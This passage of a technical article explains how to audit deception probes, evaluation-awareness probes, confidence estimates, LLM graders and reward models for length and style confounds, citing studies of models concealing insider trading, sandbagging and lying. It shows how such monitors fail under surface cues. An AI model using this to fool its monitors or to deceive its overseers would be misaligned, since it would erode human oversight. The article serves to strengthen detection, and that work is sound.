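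The activations must have contained information about the label beyond style, because otherwise training on more styles could not have restored performance on new ones. The original probes seem to have failed because nothing in their training data penalized relying on style. Kumar also checked whether the probes merely measured the model's uncertainty about the next token. The correlation with uncertainty was at most 0.454, and removing the part of the score explained by uncertainty changed AUROC by no more than 0.004.

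Formal tone had almost no effect on Devbunova's evaluation-awareness probe, so sensitivity to tone evidently varies with the probe, the property it is meant to detect and the style. A result for one deception probe therefore may not apply to another.

### The case for probes

Some probes have worked well outside their training data. In *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple instructions and role-play, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as Llama 3.3 70B concealing insider trading. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

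Apollo Research, where the work took place, noted that the probe fired far less on text unrelated to deception and might partly detect "deception-related" text instead of deception itself. The low false alarm rate was measured on ordinary chats unrelated to deception, so honest conversations about fraud could trigger false alarms much more than 1% of the time.

A probe should also beat a classifier that uses only features visible from outside the model. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) makes this comparison for monitors of language-model agents. On 762 requests unlike those in training, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.907 for a classifier using visible features. With thresholds intended to allow 5% false alarms, the monitor caught 71% of cases, below its target of 80%, and the classifier caught 62%. Activations improved detection, but most of the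 performance was available without them.

Probes often look nearly perfect when they are trained and tested on the same dataset. Natarajan and colleagues found that AUROC in this setting was at least 0.993 on nine of ten deception datasets. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on four types of lie told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Ordinary linear probes trained on other data averaged 0.47, slightly below chance, while probes trained on half of each test dataset averaged 0.93 on the other half.

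A probe that learns from the test dataset can also learn that dataset's confounds. The 0.93 is therefore evidence that activations predict the labels, but weaker evidence that they represent deception and that the probes merely failed to find a direction that transfers.

Tests of whether a probe transfers to new data give more persuasive evidence. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that the directions a probe weights most heavily seem to encode surface features of its training source, while other directions carry over to new data. An LLM judge looked at the examples that activated each direction most and least, then picked the directions that seemed likely to transfer. Probes limited to these directions closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable result on an insider-trading dataset, but only 25% on sandbagging.

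Probes may also need only a few examples of the behaviour they are meant to detect, which matters when known cases of deception are rare. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers on one to ten positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples instead of an equally small number raised the AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty.

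This result is encouraging about the amount of data needed, but it is weaker evidence about confounds. If all three of a developer's deceptive examples happen to be long, length will look like a sign of deception. A large and varied set of honest text can help because it includes long honest answers. Doubling the number of positive examples with text written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real examples. Multiplying it by 10 or 20 this way made the probes worse, apparently because they began to overfit to another confound, the language model's style.

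### A test in four steps

A developer can start with the tests of a probe that take the least work. The first two steps need no new text, and a bad result in either may show that the developer needs to replace the training data before building a harder test.

1. **Fit a length-only baseline.** Train a classifier to predict the label from the number of characters, and compare its AUROC with the probe's. Length can be a very strong predictor: Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that it predicted whether answers were correct with an AUROC of up to 0.965. If the baseline does well, compute the probe's AUROC among texts of similar length. The groups must be narrow. When *UMAS* (2026), a study of confidence in systems of several language models, split questions into four length groups, length alone still scored 0.56 within them, down from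 0.66 overall. The developer can then repeat the exercise with formatting counts.

2. **Train a source probe.** Use the same activations to predict which dataset, prompt or model each example came from. High accuracy is normal and doesn't condemn the original probe. The important check is a table of source against label. If each source has only one label, as in Sahoo and colleagues' data, no regression can separate them and the developer needs different data. If the sources overlap, run the original probe on honest examples only and see whether it separates one source from another. An AUROC near 0.5 is the right result, and a score far from it in either direction means that the probe responds to the source.

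3. **Put both classes in a shared context.** Give the honest and deceptive answers the same prompt, and take them from the same model. Repeat this with a neutral prompt, as von Klinski and colleagues did, to check whether inserting the answers causes any drop. When the property belongs to the prompt itself, a developer can match prompts instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) does this with 16 pairs of prompts that share a task, style, length and topic but present it either as a test or as a request for help. Such pairs still differ in a few words, and a probe could learn those words, so the developer should test it on pairs that signal the difference in other ways.

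4. **Build a counter-correlated set.** For each cue that might explain the probe's success, make examples in which it points the wrong way. If deceptive answers were longer in training, pair long honest answers with short deceptive ones. Change one cue at a time where possible, and measure it afterwards to confirm that it really has reversed. Von Klinski and colleagues checked that the false answer was the more likely one in every pair of their likelihood test. Report AUROC with the cue aligned, equal and reversed, along with the share of deceptive and honest answers that the probe flags at the threshold the developer intends to use. A reversed cue can push many honest answers over a fixed threshold even when the AUROC remains well above 0.5.

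## Testing a confidence estimate and the score that grades it

Labels for a confidence estimate are easier to get than labels for a deception probe, because many questions have a known answer. But models rarely give the reference answer word for word, so an automatic grader, called a correctness function, usually decides whether the two answers match. An audit has to test this grader as well as the estimate, because a bias that affects both can make a poor estimate look good.

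### How length enters the formulas

The simplest estimate is sequence probability, the probability that the model assigned to its whole answer. For an answer y of n tokens to a prompt x, it is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. None of these exceeds 1, so extra tokens can lower the product but never raise it. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.95, a 20-token answer gets 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and a 100-token answer gets about 0.006. The longer answer looks about 60 times less likely to be right, although the model was equally sure of every token. Perplexity averages over tokens, so it is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, for both answers.

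Tokens in real text vary in predictability, and averaging over them doesn't remove the effect of length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured how several scores changed with length when Llama 3.1 8B translated sentences, summarised articles and solved maths problems. Uncertainty based on sequence probability rose with length, as the formula implies. Perplexity fell with length, and so did mean token entropy, which averages how widely the model spreads its predictions for each token. This is probably because later tokens follow more context, which makes them easier to predict.

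The direction of a score's correlation with length can also vary between models. On question answering, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that perplexity correlated with length at +0.84 for a Llama model and −0.42 for a Mistral model. Perplexity's formula already divides by length, so a developer can't assume that this division makes a score independent of length.

Semantic entropy uses several sampled answers to the same question. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the score is

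SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x),

where the sum runs over the groups and p(c | x) is the probability of the meaning c. The score is zero when all the samples agree. Length enters when p(c | x) comes from adding up the sequence probabilities of the answers in a group.

Suppose five different answers to the train question say £49 in 20 tokens each, five others say £52 in 40 tokens each, and every token has a probability of 0.9. Scaled to add up to 1, the two meanings have probabilities of 0.89 and 0.11, so the semantic entropy is 0.34. If we count samples instead, each meaning has a probability of 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. The usual formula gives about half that entropy because the £52 answers are longer.

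### Stated confidence and trained classifiers

A model's stated confidence can depend on wording even though it isn't calculated by multiplying token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) gave models a fixed answer, asked how confident they were in it, and found that their stated confidence changed with how a correct answer was written. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard form of the correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. When a model had answered wrongly, it gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer.

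Familiar wording may explain part of this. The standard form of the correct answer matched what the model would have written in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the first alternative form. A test of stated confidence should therefore include several wordings of each correct answer, not just the one in the dataset.

Length seems to matter less. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) replaced a model's wrong answer with an unrelated one of similar length, and the paper's measure of confidence still fell. The test was small and used only one 3-billion-parameter model, but it is evidence that answer length alone doesn't determine the confidence a model states.

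Stated confidence and token probabilities can also disagree about the same text. In one conversational test of Qwen2.5-7B, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that the answer's likelihood rose but stated confidence did not in 172 of 200 cases. Stated confidence fell in 51 of those cases. The average drop remained after correcting for answer length, but it didn't appear consistently in other models. An audit of one kind of confidence estimate is therefore poor evidence about another, even on the same model.

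A trained classifier, like a probe, can learn any surface feature that separates right from wrong answers in its training data, such as length. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* reports that always choosing the shortest candidate answer is correct 88.8% of the time on its version of TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.9% of the time on HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting made-up answers. The researchers excluded both datasets.

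They kept datasets on which picking the shortest candidate did worse than chance, but length can still help identify the correct answer on those datasets. On one of them, FACTOR-wiki, the shortest of four candidates was correct only 3% of the time. Choosing at random among the other three would score about 32%, compared with 25% for choosing among all four. A length baseline should therefore be tried both ways, favoring shorter candidates and favoring longer ones.

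### The length of the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the length of this trace can serve as a confidence estimate, where a shorter trace means higher confidence. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten datasets with models derived from Qwen2.5. The average AUROC of trace length was within about 0.03 of the average for stated confidence. For the 32-billion-parameter models, putting the two scores on the same scale and adding them gave the best result in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt.

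If wrong answers do follow longer traces, trace length carries information about correctness, so it isn't necessarily a confound here. An audit has to examine why the relationship holds, because that determines whether it will hold on other questions.

Hard questions may need more steps. To test this explanation, Devic and colleagues grouped 10,000 maths questions by difficulty, as rated by GPT-4o. Trace length still did better than chance within each group. This weakens difficulty as an explanation but doesn't rule it out, because GPT-4o's ratings may miss some of what makes a question hard for the model.

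Training might also create the link. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, divides each response's contribution to training by its length, which favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a variant without this division. The average AUROC of trace length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant. The division therefore isn't necessary for the link, but both gains are small.

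Devic and colleagues favour another explanation, based on words such as "maybe" and "wait", which tend to appear where the model could continue in several ways. The number of these "forking tokens" had a median correlation above 0.8 with trace length and predicted correctness about as well as length did. Althoubi found something similar for hedging words, whose AUROC for one model on competition maths fell from 0.807 to 0.474 after a correction for length. Althoubi concludes that hedge counts are an indirect measure of length. However, the correction can't show which comes first, because doubt could cause both the hedging and the extra length.

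The two papers also disagree about whether trace length becomes useful only after reasoning training. Devic and colleagues found little signal in the base models. On competition maths, Althoubi found an average AUROC of 0.872 for models that reasoned and 0.878 for models that didn't, and a model with no reasoning training had the highest value. Question format probably explains the disagreement. In Althoubi's results, length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. Devic and colleagues used mostly knowledge and multiple-choice questions. For all eight models Althoubi tested, length's AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other benchmarks than on MATH-500, the main set of maths problems.

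Guessing explains part of the difference between formats, because a confidence estimate can't distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions correctly. If it could reliably answer some questions and guessed the rest at random, it could reliably answer 18% of them, and 53% of its correct answers were lucky. The best possible AUROC is then 0.47 + 0.53/2, or 0.735. Agreement between samples scored 0.605, which is less poor compared with that limit than with 1. If tempting wrong options make the guesses worse than chance, the model can reliably answer more than 18% of the questions, and the limit is higher.

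More elaborate scores can turn out to measure trace length. DeepConf scores each token by how concentrated the model's predictions are, averages these scores over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, and keeps the lowest average. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested it on 500 maths problems with 16 traces each, comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem:

| Problems | DeepConf | Length alone | DeepConf after removing length |
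|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 0.585 | 0.715 | 0.486 |
| School maths | 0.625 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

Taking the minimum accounts for much of this, because a longer trace gives the average more chances to reach a low point. Similarly, a longer response gives a probe that takes the maximum more chances to raise a false alarm. Mallappa showed the effect within single traces on competition problems, where extending a trace from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens lowered the score by 0.74. With the same tokens shuffled, the score dropped by only 0.15, because averaging over shuffled tokens smooths out the slow drifts that produce low points.

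The test used one 1.5-billion-parameter model, and only 31 of the competition problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. The interval for the corrected AUROC on those problems runs from 0.372 to 0.607, so a modest signal could remain. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) provides a counter-example with a method that uses how confidence changes along a trace. For each question, the researchers split 512 traces into shorter and longer halves, and the method beat majority voting in both. Lengths still vary within each half, but a score that only measured length should have lost much of its advantage.

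Padding the trace is a more direct test than either comparison. *U-Space* (2026) found that wrong answers had longer traces on all four of its benchmarks, with median lengths 1.33 to 4.79 times those of correct answers. It then kept the question and answer fixed and padded the traces with text that should not change the model's certainty. The uncertainty scores still changed, and whether they rose or fell depended on how they combined the tokens. A developer can run the same test on any score that takes the trace as input.

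Traces that reach the token limit need separate treatment. They have no answer, so a grader counts them as wrong, and they are the longest traces. In Mallappa's data, 17.7% of the traces for competition problems hit the limit. Including them would have raised trace length's score for detecting traces that were plainly unfinished.

Even without such traces, how well length works as a confidence estimate depends on the model. *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a score based on whether a model checks its work after expressing doubt, describes both trace length and stated confidence as inconsistent across models.

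### When the grader has the same bias

Many studies of confidence estimates grade answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Recall (R) is the length of this sequence divided by the number of words in the reference, and precision (P) is its length divided by the number of words in the answer. The usual score, F1, combines them as 2PR/(P + R).

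For the train question, the reference answer is "£49". If an answer of n words contains it, recall is 1, precision is 1/n and F1 is 2/(n + 1). "They pay £49" scores 0.5, and "The two adults and three children pay £49 altogether" scores 0.2. Both answers are right, but with a threshold of 0.3, which several studies use, the grader accepts the short one and rejects the long one. Sequence probability is also likely to be lower for the long answer, so the grader's mistake makes it look like a good confidence estimate.

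Santilli and colleagues call this a mutual bias, and tested how much it matters. They applied eight confidence estimates to answers from four language models on four question-answering datasets, and graded the answers with seven correctness functions. The estimates included sequence probability, perplexity, semantic entropy and trained classifiers. The correctness functions included measures of word overlap such as ROUGE-L, measures that compare embeddings, and two graders based on language models. The graders were Qwen2.5-72B with a grading prompt and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts agree.

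Changing only the correctness function changed which confidence estimates ranked highest. Two baselines that just counted tokens or characters were competitive with actual confidence estimates under the word-overlap and embedding measures, but ranked last under the two language-model graders.

Four people judged each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to find out which graders to trust. The language-model graders agreed best with the people. Among answers on which all four people agreed, ROUGE-L's F1 score depended heavily on length, while AlignScore separated right from wrong answers at any length.

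ROUGE-L recall had the next-highest agreement with people. Its formula ignores the answer's length, so it doesn't penalise extra words, but a model can exploit this by listing several possible answers. Setting a threshold was also a problem for the word-overlap and embedding measures, because the best threshold varied with the dataset and with how wordy the answers were.

A grader's mistakes do not always favour one estimate over another. Let A be the true AUROC of a confidence estimate. Let a be the share of answers marked correct that are really wrong, and b the share of answers marked incorrect that are really right. Assume that, among answers that are truly right, the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the estimate, and likewise among those that are truly wrong. The measured AUROC compares a random answer marked correct with a random answer marked incorrect, which gives four cases:

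| Answer marked correct | Answer marked incorrect | Share of pairs | Chance that the first has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Right | Right | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | ab | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5).

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an estimate with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.71, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 has a measured AUROC of 0.64. Both values move towards chance, but the better estimate still scores higher, as it does whenever a + b is below 1. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07, so a study needs more data to detect it.

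Random grading errors lower the measured AUROC more when most answers are correct. If half the answers are correct and a grader flips 10% of labels at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. If 90% are correct, the same error rate lowers it to about 0.65, because half of the answers marked incorrect are actually correct.

Mutual bias breaks the assumption behind the formula. Take 50 short answers and 50 long ones, with half of each group truly correct. A grader that favours short answers produces these labels:

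| | Marked correct | Marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 10 |
| Long | 20 | 30 |

In this example, a confidence estimate that gives every short answer the same high score and every long answer the same low one carries no information about correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.50. Its measured AUROC is calculated from the 2,400 pairs that match one of the 60 answers marked correct with one of the 40 marked incorrect. In 40 × 30 = 1,200 pairs, the answer marked correct is short and the other is long, so the estimate ranks them as the grader does. In another 40 × 10 + 20 × 30 = 1,000 pairs, the answers are both short or both long, and each tie counts as half. The measured AUROC is therefore (1,200 + 500)/2,400, or 0.71.

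This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the grader made as few mistakes as these totals allow, by accepting 15 wrong short answers and rejecting 5 correct long ones. Then a = 15/60 = 0.25 and b = 5/40 = 0.125. An estimate that ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.70 would have a measured AUROC of only 0.5 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.625, far below that of the useless estimate.

The grader in this example labels 80% of the answers correctly, so its overall accuracy might not raise concern. Checking short and long answers separately would show that it accepts 15 of the 25 wrong short answers and none of the 25 wrong long ones. An audit should therefore have people label a sample of short and long answers, and report how often the grader accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones in each group.

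### Whether an LLM judge solves the problem

Santilli and colleagues recommend using an LLM judge as the grader where possible, but they tested their judges under favourable conditions. The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", every question had a short reference answer, and the judge saw that reference. Checking a sentence for the answer £49 is much easier than grading an essay, so the judges' preference for longer text could have little effect on the result. They acknowledge that their judge may not work as well on other tasks, and advise checking any judge against human judgments before using it on a new task.

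*The Illusion of Progress* supports the advice but also gives a reason to doubt that it is enough. When GPT-4o-mini replaced ROUGE-L as the grader of Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports a 45.9% drop by dividing the difference by the lower figure, but the drop is 31% of the original value. In a separate test on the same dataset, repeating an answer's sentences raised the measured AUROC from 0.852 to as much as 0.964, although the repetition added no information.

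Some researchers still defend ROUGE-L for short answers. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) calls ROUGE-L reliable for the datasets it uses, because it works like marking an exam by keywords, but recommends more robust labels for long text. The paper's method uses effective rank, which measures how many directions a model's internal states spread across. When *The Illusion of Progress* tested a score of this kind on the Mistral answers, switching from ROUGE-L to the judge lowered the score's AUROC from 0.925 to 0.678. ROUGE-L is harder to defend for models that turn a one-word answer into a full sentence.

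The judge did not push the length baselines to the bottom, however. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader and five example answers in each prompt, the average AUROCs over three datasets were:

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore (variation in internal states between samples) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
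| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length among ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

For Mistral, the average length of ten answers predicted errors better than perplexity and Eigenscore did. Wrong answers may have been longer because a model that doesn't know the answer can write at length without giving one. The grading also counted refusals as wrong, and a refusal is often longer than a one-word answer. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini may have graded long answers more strictly.

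Overall agreement with people can't distinguish these explanations. On 200 answers, many chosen because the two graders disagreed, the judge's agreement score with people was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE. A judge could score 0.72 and still make most of its mistakes on long answers.

Averaging over several judges reduces random variation in the score but does not remove a bias that all the judges share. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that AUROC measured with a single judge can have a standard deviation of up to 0.04 from the choice of judge and prompt, about as large as many differences between estimates. Averaging over four judges roughly halved this deviation, and using more than ten added little benefit. Even with averaged judges, answer length was among the best three of 14 measures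 in 31% of cases, compared with 12.5% for perplexity.

The same paper shows that a researcher can change how well a confidence measure ranks by choosing a different grader. Picking the most favourable correctness function for each measure raised perplexity's share of top-three places to 44% and answer length's to 56%. A study should therefore fix its grader before comparing estimates, or report results for several graders.

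The case for judges is weaker beyond short questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested them on writing tasks with strict constraints that a program can check. Most judges ranked the confidence estimates quite differently from the program. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, gave a related ranking. A valid text can have completely different content from the reference, so a judge that checks for the same meaning will reject it.

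Vashurin and colleagues found that ratings from AlignScore, one of the two graders Santilli and colleagues recommend, rose slightly with the length of a summary. They suggest that longer summaries capture more of the essential content. That is plausible, but a grader with a mild preference for length would produce the same trend, and summaries have no exact answer that could show which explanation is right.

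Programs make better graders where the task allows it. Unit tests can check code, and a numerical comparison can check a maths answer. A program's grades can still depend on length if it fails to find the answer in some responses. Althoubi's grader marked a multiple-choice response as wrong when it couldn't identify the chosen option, and the responses where this happened were usually longer, especially from the Gemma models. Reporting how many responses the program couldn't read in each length group would reveal this problem.

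### Probes and reward models graded by a judge

Neither derivation requires the score to be a confidence estimate, so mutual bias can inflate the measured performance of any signal evaluated against an LLM judge's labels.

In the earlier invented dataset of 400 short and 400 long answers, half of them deceptive, a judge mislabelled 40 short honest answers as deceptive. If a developer used the judge's labels to test a deception probe as well as to train it, a probe that detects deception perfectly would have a measured AUROC of 0.95, because it correctly gives those 40 answers low scores. A probe that had learned to repeat the judge's mistake would score 1.00, so the test would favour the worse probe.

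Holding out part of the data doesn't help, since the held-out labels contain the same mistake. Santilli and colleagues trained classifiers on labels from an LLM judge and on labels from ROUGE-L recall. How good these classifiers appeared compared with other estimates varied widely with the grader. A developer who trains a probe on a judge's labels should test it on labels from another source, preferably people or an exact check.

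Developers usually measure a reward model by how often it agrees with a judge about which of two responses is better. If a judge picks the longer response in 70 of 100 pairs whose responses are equally good, a reward model that always prefers the longer one will agree with the judge 70% of the time, even though neither response is better. The GSM8K test avoids this problem because the correctness of a maths answer doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. For open-ended responses, developers can make versions of the same pairs with the lengths reversed and check whether agreement changes.

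Santilli and colleagues suggest that word choice and style might also affect both a model's stated confidence and the judge that grades its answers. A model might report high confidence in a wrong answer that it worded firmly, and the judge might accept the answer because of its firm tone. To test this, a developer can rewrite wrong answers in a firm and a hesitant style, then measure the stated confidence and the share of answers the judge accepts for each style. If only the confidence changes, the estimate is sensitive to tone, but the judge's grades can still reveal the error. If both rise with the firmer style, the measured AUROC will be too high, and the developer needs a different grader before comparing estimates.

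## Correcting the training data or the score

A developer who finds a surface bias in a signal can change the examples it learns from or adjust the scores it produces. New training data can teach the signal to separate style from content, but only if the developer can retrain it. Adjusting the scores takes seconds and works on signals the developer can't modify, but it requires an estimate of how much of each score comes from length or formatting.

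### Preference pairs that separate style from quality

If the preferred response in a pair is both more accurate and longer, a reward model can fit the label by rewarding either property. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) presents Crome, which adds two kinds of pairs to the training data. In causal pairs, a language model improves or degrades one task-relevant quality of a response, and the better version is labeled as preferred. In neutral pairs, the responses differ in style but neither is better, because their relevant content is the same or both are irrelevant to the prompt.

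A simple way to train on a neutral pair is to count it as half a win for each response. If d is the difference between their rewards, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d).

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, and it rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. Training therefore pushes the rewards closer together, regardless of which response has the richer style.

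*RRM* (2024) also adds artificial pairs. It attributes the bias to reward models failing to distinguish signals that depend on the prompt, such as relevance, from artefacts that don't, such as length or bold text. The paper reports that training on the added pairs makes reward models more accurate and improves the chat models trained with them. The two responses in an added pair can still differ in style as well as relevance, because the paper leaves matching their artefacts to future work.

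*OffsetBias* (2024) adds training pairs in which the worse response looks appealing but has serious errors. Its judge, built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, got 23.5% of length comparisons right before training, 76.5% after training on ordinary data and 85.3% with the added pairs. There were only 34 comparisons, so the added pairs produced three more correct verdicts, compared with 18 from ordinary training. Across all six biases in the benchmark, the added pairs raised accuracy from 66.3% to 85.0%, but half of that gain came from a single category unrelated to style. A reward model trained with the same kind of data got 82.4% of the length comparisons right.

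### Judges and reward models trained against named biases

Zhou and colleagues created training examples for each bias in their benchmark. For style biases, GPT-4o wrote extra answers that contained subtle errors and displayed one chosen cue, such as length, formatting or a confident tone. GPT-4o then checked whether the original good answer was still better, and the 11.9% of new examples that failed this check were removed.

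The researchers briefly trained a judge on reasoning written by GPT-4o, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for picking the better response. They trained reward models with a contrastive loss, which raises the good answer's score above the scores of all the wrong answers at once. The table gives percentages for signals built on Qwen2.5-7B. The column for changed verdicts counts verdicts that were right but became wrong when the researchers added the cue to the worse answer.

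| Signal and training data | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Accuracy before the edit | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, untrained | 26.9 | 71.8 | 61.4 |
| Judge, ordinary data | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 |
| Judge, OffsetBias data | 20.5 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Judge, data on named biases | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| Reward model, ordinary data | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 |
| Reward model, OffsetBias data | 29.6 | 77.4 | 60.9 |
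| Reward model, data on named biases | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 |

Most of the reward model's improvement came from the new data. Training on the new examples with the ordinary loss reduced the share of overturned verdicts from 33.3% to 14.4%, while using the contrastive loss without them reduced it only to 30.4%.

But the accuracies after the edit are suspiciously high. Adding a misleading cue to the worse answer shouldn't help an unbiased judge, yet it raised accuracy by about five points for both signals. In training, the extra answers that displayed a cue were always wrong, so the signals may have learned to treat the cue as a sign of error. This would be overcorrection, where fixing one bias creates the opposite one. The share of overturned verdicts can't reveal overcorrection because the benchmark never puts the stylistic cue on the better answer.

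RM-Bench does have such comparisons, but Zhou and colleagues report only the average over all its styles. That average was 71.3% for the reward model, up from 69.8% with ordinary training, and 59.3% for the judge, down from 61.8%. The reward model's rise is some evidence against a serious reversal, though a gain on the Hard comparisons could have offset a loss on the Easy ones.

How much counter-correlated data to add depends on the imbalance in the original data. Suppose the longer response wins 600 of 1,000 pairs. Adding 200 pairs in which the shorter response wins makes the split even. If 1,000 such pairs are added instead, the longer response wins only 30% of the combined pairs, and a reward model can lower its loss by penalising length. This may have happened with the newer Skywork models.

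### A lie probe trained on forced falsehoods

Most of the lie probes in the earlier stress tests were trained on data in which the true answer was also likely and followed instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues built a probe from data in which these properties sometimes conflict. In one training example, the system prompt instructs the model to answer "No" to everything, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert each possible answer in turn, labeling "Yes" honest although it disobeys the instruction, and "No" deceptive although the model considers it far more likely. The rest of the training data consists of plain and negated statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols.

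On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.976 when true and false answers shared a role-play prompt. It scored 1.000 on each of the three confounder tests, which reverse likelihood, format compliance and persona belief. The perfect scores are weaker evidence than the role-play result, because the researchers designed the training data to remove these confounds but included no role-play in it.

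The Marks/Bürger Lie probe learns from the same statements about cities and vocabulary, but without the forced answers. Adding forced answers on just those two topics raised AUROC from 0.105 to 1.000 for format compliance and from 0.885 to 0.975 under a shared role-play prompt. The benefit wasn't limited to one kind of instruction, since the forced answers were yes or no, while the format test uses numbers in brackets.

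The probe did less well on Gemma 3 27B. Its AUROC under a shared role-play prompt was 0.900, compared with 0.934 for the DolusChat probe. For one character, a British wizard from the Harry Potter books, its AUROC was only 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that further confounds remain. Counter-correlated examples only help with confounds that the developer has thought of or that happen to work in a similar way.

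None of this training data varies tone. The closest test for a probe is Kumar's training on several writing styles.

Confidence estimates are harder to correct through data than trained classifiers, because an estimate calculated from token probabilities has no labelled examples to rebalance. A developer can still control for length when testing the estimate. In *U-Space*, the length of the reasoning alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.686, almost the same as a supervised method at 0.688. With length controlled, the AUROC of length fell to 0.524, while that of the paper's own predictor fell by only 0.018. Such a test helps a developer choose an estimate that measures more than length, though it doesn't improve the estimate itself.

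### Regression on a leaderboard

Regression can correct scores without any retraining. AlpacaEval ranks chat models by how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers their answers to a baseline model's on 805 instructions. Its creators originally left length uncontrolled, because people had similar preferences in the data they analysed, but developers could then raise their models' scores by making answers longer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would have been at equal lengths. They fit

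P(model's answer wins) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(ΔL/s) + ψγₓ).

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, ΔL is the difference in length, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The last term allows for instruction x being unusually hard or easy. The corrected win rate is the average of the predictions with ΔL set to zero.

The tanh function limits the effect of very large differences in length. If a model has no real advantage and φ = 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a 68% chance of winning, and an answer three standard deviations longer has a 73% chance. After the correction, both chances are 50%.

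Dubois and colleagues tested the method by instructing models to be concise or detailed. Before the correction, the win rate of GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline, ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on the instruction. After the correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The range for Claude 2.1 narrowed less, from between 9.2% and 24.4% to between 18.2% and 30.3%. Some of the remaining gap may be legitimate, because a concise answer can leave out something useful.

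After the correction, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. This suggests that the correction removed more bias than real quality. However, the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the voters may favour long answers too.

A developer can also exploit a length correction by shortening a model's answers to questions it handles badly. The regression can then attribute those losses to length and raise the model's score. Dubois and colleagues reduce this risk by penalising large values of the length coefficient φ, so that the regression attributes as much of the poor performance as possible to the model term θ.

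LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Chatbot Arena, used a similar method to correct its human votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the regression, which adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z).

The β values measure the strength of the two models, z lists the differences between their answers in length, headers, bold text and lists, and γ holds the weight of each difference. The length difference is divided by the combined length of the two answers, so 500 versus 520 tokens counts as 0.02 and 20 versus 40 tokens counts as 0.33.

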